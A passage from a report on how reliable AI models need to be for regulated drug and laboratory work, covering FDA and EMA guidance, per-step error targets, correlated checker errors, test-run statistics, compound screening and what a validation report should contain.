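### How reliable is reliable enough?

Neither the FDA draft nor Annex 22 sets a numerical threshold for accuracy or reliability, and the joint principles are more general than either. The FDA draft says only that studies of repeatability "may help" to measure uncertainty. Annex 22 requires identical outputs from identical inputs but does not say how many times a company must repeat a test. Part 11 likewise requires consistent performance without saying how to demonstrate it.

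None of these texts specifically requires tests of long tasks. But under both drafts, test data should match the intended use, so a regulator could reasonably ask for such a test. If a language model will work through 500 patient records in one run, testing it on one record at a time does not match the intended use. A company could easily overlook this because neither draft mentions task length.

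There is a good case for tying the rules to how the AI is used. If the vial system misses 1% of underfilled vials, the manufacturer still has its sample measurements, but if Drug A's model misses 1% of the people who will have the reaction, those people go home with no other safeguard. A single threshold would be too strict for one use or too lax for the other. EMA's *Summary notes* (2026), from a February meeting with industry, similarly say that many issues depend on context and that "very detailed rules may not be feasible".

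The FDA is considering the same approach for medical devices that use generative AI. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the agency's proposal to consider how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, and wants the agency to refine it.

The objection is that companies don't know what result they need. The FDA draft says that high-risk models should meet stricter criteria, but doesn't say how strict. The developer of Drug A could follow all seven steps and still not know whether detecting 96% of reactions was enough. Two companies with equally good evidence might get different decisions. RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reports that companies and academics have asked the FDA for specific metrics and goals in a planned trial programme.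 EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) also calls "predictable guardrails" for industry essential.

Annex 22 requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the target can differ between uses. But companies must first measure how well the existing process works, and a poor process sets a low target. A model that matches the existing process on average can also carry a new risk, because one model used at ten factories may make the same mistake at all of them, whereas ten inspectors would probably make different mistakes.

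The FDA's answer is for companies to discuss the risk and their test plan with the agency early. This can settle the question for one product, but other companies may never learn what the agency accepted. These discussions also depend on experienced agency staff. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the FDA's commissioner and its chief AI officer were among several senior officials to leave. Tala Fakhouri, whom the 2025 draft listed as a contact for questions, told Bilodeau it was unclear who was now leading the agency's AI work.

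## Calculating the reliability a scientific use requires

The accuracy a model needs for a scientific use depends on how much harm an unnoticed error would do, and a laboratory can calculate a target from that harm. A model whose ideas are wrong half the time can still be useful if a cheap experiment tests each one, but a model that is wrong once in a hundred times may be too unreliable to choose doses in a trial.

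### From the cost of an error to a target

Suppose a laboratory uses a model for a data analysis with 200 steps. If an error goes unnoticed, the laboratory will waste $50,000 on a follow-up experiment. It will accept an average loss of $500 per analysis, so the chance of an undetected error can be at most 500/50,000, or 1%.

That 1% has to cover all 200 steps. If errors are independent and any undetected error spoils the result, the rate of undetected errors per step, u, must satisfy

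(1 − u)²⁰⁰ ≥ 0.99

This allows an undetected error rate of about 0.005% per step, or one in 20,000 steps. For risks this small, dividing 1% by 200 gives almost the same answer.

A checker makes the target easier to reach. If it catches 95% of errors and the laboratory corrects them, only one error in 20 gets through. The model itself can then make errors on 0.1% of steps. For a total acceptable risk R, n steps and a checker that catches a share c of errors, the highest acceptable error rate per step is about

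e = R / (n(1 − c))

Few checkers cover every step equally well. Suppose a checker catches 95% of errors in 190 steps of code but can't assess the other ten steps, which involve interpretation. If each step has a 0.1% chance of error, the ten unchecked steps carry about a 1% risk of an undetected error, slightly more than the other 190 combined. Having an expert review those ten steps would help more than improving the code checker.

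Aviation regulators reached their best-known target by dividing up a total risk in the same way. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces the target to the British certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The British regulator estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. It therefore limited severe accidents caused by aircraft systems to one per 10 million flight hours. It assumed that an aircraft's systems could fail catastrophically in at most 100 ways, so it allowed each of these failures a probability of one in a billion per flight hour.

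The FAA still uses that figure for failures that would kill several people. For failures that might distress or injure passengers, the limit is around one in 100,000. These limits don't require anyone to put a price on a death, so this approach is more suitable than the $500 calculation when patients are at risk.

### Where the independence assumption fails

The 1% limit is safe even if errors cluster together, because the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the chances at each step. But the error rate per step may be higher in a 200-step task than in the short task used to measure it, which would make the limit unsafe.

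The formula that Hou, Zhou and colleagues fitted to their accuracy cliffs multiplies the error rate by between 1.003 and 1.10 for each extra step. If a model starts with an undetected error rate of 0.005%, a factor of 1.003 would raise its risk over 200 steps from 1% to 1.8%. A factor of 1.01 would raise it to 7%, and with 1.05 the model would almost certainly fail. These factors come from artificial tasks and 2025 models, so they are unsuitable for adjusting a target for other work, but they are a good reason to test at full length.

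A checker may also miss the errors that the model tends to make. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models that judged other models' answers overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company. Using another type of judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", another kind of automated judge, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

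A checker that catches 95% of deliberately planted errors might therefore catch a much smaller share of the model's own errors. If it caught only half of them, the risk in the 200-step example would rise from 1% to nearly 10%.

Software engineers had the same problem with programs written by people. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program. Across a million test inputs, versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. There is even less reason to expect independent errors from two models trained on similar text.

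### How many test runs a claim needs

If a model completes n independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. For example, a model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Completing 300 runs without a failure is therefore good evidence that a model's failure rate is below 1%.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate supported |
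|---|---|
| 300 | under 1% |
| 3,000 | under 0.1% |
| 30,000 | under 0.01% |
| 300,000 | under 0.001% |

Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a letter by researchers from Rabanser's group, says agents working autonomously in critical infrastructure will probably need to be 99.9% to 99.999% reliable. Showing this by testing alone would take between 3,000 and 300,000 runs without a failure.

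For the 200-step analysis, 300 clean runs are enough to support the 1% target. They contain 60,000 steps, the same number of clean steps needed to support an error rate of 0.005% per step. Testing complete analyses therefore takes no more steps than testing individual steps separately, and it also captures any effect of the analysis's length on the error rate.

A single failure raises the number of runs needed from 300 to about 475, and two failures raise it to about 630. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. The laboratory should decide beforehand how many runs to do and how many failures to allow, because extending the test until the model passes would make the bound too optimistic.

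The rule also requires the runs to be independent. Hou, Zhou and colleagues' Pauli-string problems were so closely related that 100 of them counted as about 20 independent problems. If the runs were as closely related, 300 clean runs would count as only about 60 and support a failure rate of under 5%.

Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a count of zero means little unless readers know how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same is true of model errors. If reviewers notice only half of the failures, 300 runs with no observed failures support only the claim that the failure rate is under 2%.

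Applying the rule can greatly change a result. *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel* describes a search for RNA features that occur in liver tumours but not in normal tissue. By one criterion, the calculation cut from 981 to 8 the number of candidates with adequate support for their absence from normal tissue.

### Screening 10,000 compounds

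A per-run failure rate is the wrong measure for some uses. Suppose a model screens 10,000 compounds, 50 of which are active against a disease. It finds 90% of the active compounds and wrongly flags 5% of the inactive ones.

| | Active | Inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 498 | 543 |
| Rejected | 5 | 9,452 | 9,457 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Only 8% of the flagged compounds are active, but the model is still useful because the laboratory can find 45 of the 50 active compounds by testing 543 instead of 10,000. The model's overall accuracy of 95% is misleading, since a model that rejected every compound would score 99.5%.

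Laboratory tests will expose the 498 false hits, but nobody will notice the five missed compounds because nobody tests what the model rejected. Testing 300 rejected compounds at random would have only about a 15% chance of finding any of the five. If all 300 proved inactive, the upper bound from the 3/n rule would still be about 95 missed compounds.

Adding known active compounds to the list is a more efficient test. If the model flags 90 out of 100, it probably finds between 82% and 95% of compounds like them. But the known compounds must resemble the ones the laboratory hopes to discover, and the model must not have learned about them in training.

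Whether five misses are acceptable depends on the purpose. A company that needs one promising compound loses little. But if the 50 compounds were toxic and the model was screening for safety, it would pass five toxic compounds as harmless.

### How errors come to light

The table compares five scientific uses by how people usually discover errors and which errors they may never see.

| Use | How errors come to light | What may stay hidden | What to measure |
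|---|---|---|---|
| Idea generation | An expert or experiment rejects the idea | Better ideas the model never suggested | Useful ideas per idea tested |
| Literature review | A reader opens the cited papers | Relevant studies the model missed | Misquotations, and the share of known studies found |
| Data analysis | Someone repeats the analysis by another method | A plausible number from an unsuitable method | Undetected errors per complete analysis |
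| Compound selection | Laboratory tests expose false hits | Active compounds the model rejected | Share of known active compounds found |
| Safety evidence | Later studies find harm, or patients suffer it | Rare harms and missing cases | Missed harms, with an upper bound |

Idea generation can tolerate the most errors, provided that testing an idea takes little time and money. Safety evidence needs the strictest limit on errors, because a missed error may not be discovered until it harms a patient.

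The reliability that data analysis requires is easy to underestimate, because its errors look like ordinary results and peer review is unlikely to catch them. *(Errors in statistical tests)3* notes that reviewers seldom have the data and code, and would rarely have time to check them if they did. A published study may report dozens of estimates, any of which could later be used in a policy analysis.

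### Validation in laboratories and aircraft

Laboratories already have a procedure for deciding whether to trust a measuring method. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Q2(R2) Guideline on validation of analytical procedures* (2023) covers methods for measuring a medicine's content and impurities. Before testing, the laboratory writes down what the method is for and what performance it needs. It then tests the method on reference materials with known properties to measure its accuracy and its precision (how closely repeated results agree).

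The laboratory also has to show that similar substances don't interfere with the measurement. One way is to compare the results with those of a second method, ideally one that works on a different principle. This would be a good rule for checking language models too, since a database lookup is less likely than a second model to share the first model's mistakes.

Some or all of the tests may need to be repeated if the method changes or moves to another laboratory. A similar rule might have revealed that the manufacturing tool never rated a problem as high risk after a company moved the tool from a sterile factory to a packaging site.

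This procedure works well when the acceptable error rate is high enough to measure, but testing for the rarest failures takes too long. Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Observing one failure would take more than a million years on average with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the levels of software reliability anyone can scientifically justify are "relatively modest".

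Aviation therefore relies on design as well as testing. The FAA requires that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers must check that backup systems are independent, and must match the rigour of their development process to the harm a fault could do. The FAA considers it infeasible to quantify the probability of crew errors, and asks manufacturers to verify that the crew will notice a warning and have time to act on it.

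A laboratory could apply both ideas. It should not rely on a model's output as the only safeguard against serious harm, and it should be wary of assuming that a human reviewer catches 95% of errors unless it has measured this.

### Comparing models with people

The fair comparison for a model is people doing the same work, who also make many errors. *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart* found six errors in 1,100 values that staff copied from medical records, or about 0.5%, even though they entered the data twice. At that rate, 200 values would have a 63% chance of containing at least one error. The 0.005% target is a hundred times stricter, but it counts only errors that spoil the result, and a mistyped height may not.

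Human error rates also differ greatly between places. Across the four sites in *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa*, initial error rates ranged from 0.02% to 2.12% of values. Two people entered the data separately, and staff corrected every error they found by comparing the entries. This method can't detect an error if both people typed the same wrong value.

Tasks that require more judgement have much higher error rates. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites a study in which one person working alone made errors in about 30% of the data they extracted from papers, counting even small discrepancies as errors. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* combined 27 studies and estimated that 11.9% of references seriously misrepresented their source.

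Human checkers also miss errors. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which a journal added nine major errors to papers and sent the papers to 607 reviewers. The reviewers found 2.6 of the errors on average.

These figures are a good argument against demanding perfection from models, but they don't justify accepting any model that matches the human average. A model that misquoted one reference in eight would keep the error rate as bad as it is now and produce errors much faster. The most useful comparison is to give people and the model the same tasks and checks, then measure the errors that remain.

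### Do strict targets hold back research?

Proving that a model meets a strict reliability target can be impractical. If an expert needs a day to check each complete analysis, checking 300 runs would take more than a working year, and checking 3,000 would take over a decade. Developers would replace the model long before the longer test ended. Meanwhile, researchers would go without a tool that might already be better than their current method.

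However, undetected errors spread. *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial* examined 127 trial papers that researchers had used in systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies. Journals had corrected 24 of them, a count that excludes papers whose errors nobody noticed. Six of the 38 corrected errors were serious enough to affect a study's conclusions. *Improving the peer-review process and editorial quality* (Margalida and Colomer, 2016) found that corrections took an average of 136 days at *Science* and 233 days at *Nature*.

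If an error costs $50,000, cutting its probability from 5% to 1% saves an average of $2,000 per analysis, so the stricter target is worthwhile if the extra checking and delay cost less than that. If nine other groups would also waste $50,000 each by relying on the result, an error costs $500,000 in total. Keeping the average loss at $500 per analysis, the same as a 1% risk of losing $50,000, then requires an error probability of no more than 0.1%.

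The strictest targets therefore make most sense for results that others will use without testing them again. A laboratory can explore with a less reliable model as long as it checks a finding properly before publishing it or adding it to a shared database. Applying the strict target to every exploratory run would cause most of the delay that critics fear and stop few more errors from spreading.

### What a test report should contain

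A test report should let another laboratory judge whether the results apply to its own work. The table gives invented entries for the 200-step analysis.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Use | Analysing blood tests from animal studies, with software checks and a statistician's review |
| Target, set before testing | Under 1% chance of an undetected error per analysis |
| System | Exact model version, instructions, tools, thinking setting and checker |
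| Task length | All 200 steps in one run, as in normal use |
| Main test | 500 new analyses with known answers, one run each |
| Repeated runs | 50 of the analyses, five more times each, with some instructions reworded |
| Errors before checking | 20 runs contained an error, and the checks caught 19 |
| Result | One undetected error in 500 runs, with a 95% upper bound of 0.95% |
| Known failure types | Confuses units when one table uses several |
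| Confidence | Stated 96% on average, and 96% of runs were right before checking; 12 of the 20 wrong runs were among the 50 with the lowest confidence |
| Retesting | After any change to the model, instructions, tools or checker |

The model narrowly meets its target. The main result excludes the repeated runs because they cover only 50 different analyses, and counting them would make the evidence look stronger than it is. The repeated runs show whether a model that succeeds once can do so again.

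The confidence entry needs both parts, because average confidence can match the success rate without indicating which runs to check. A reviewer who checked only the 50 least confident runs would find 12 of the 20 wrong ones and miss eight.

The report should also count runs that crashed or that somebody restarted, and describe any help people gave. Otherwise, a reader might mistake a closely supervised system's performance for the model's own. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers can improve reliability scores without fixing the underlying faults. Generating new test cases for each round would make this harder.

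A laboratory that changes one instruction may be able to retest only the steps it affects instead of repeating all 500 runs, much as the guideline for laboratory methods allows partial revalidation. When a developer updates a closed model, the laboratory usually can't tell what has changed, so it should repeat the full test. A newer version may be better overall but worse at the task in question, as Claude Opus 4.8 was at counting.
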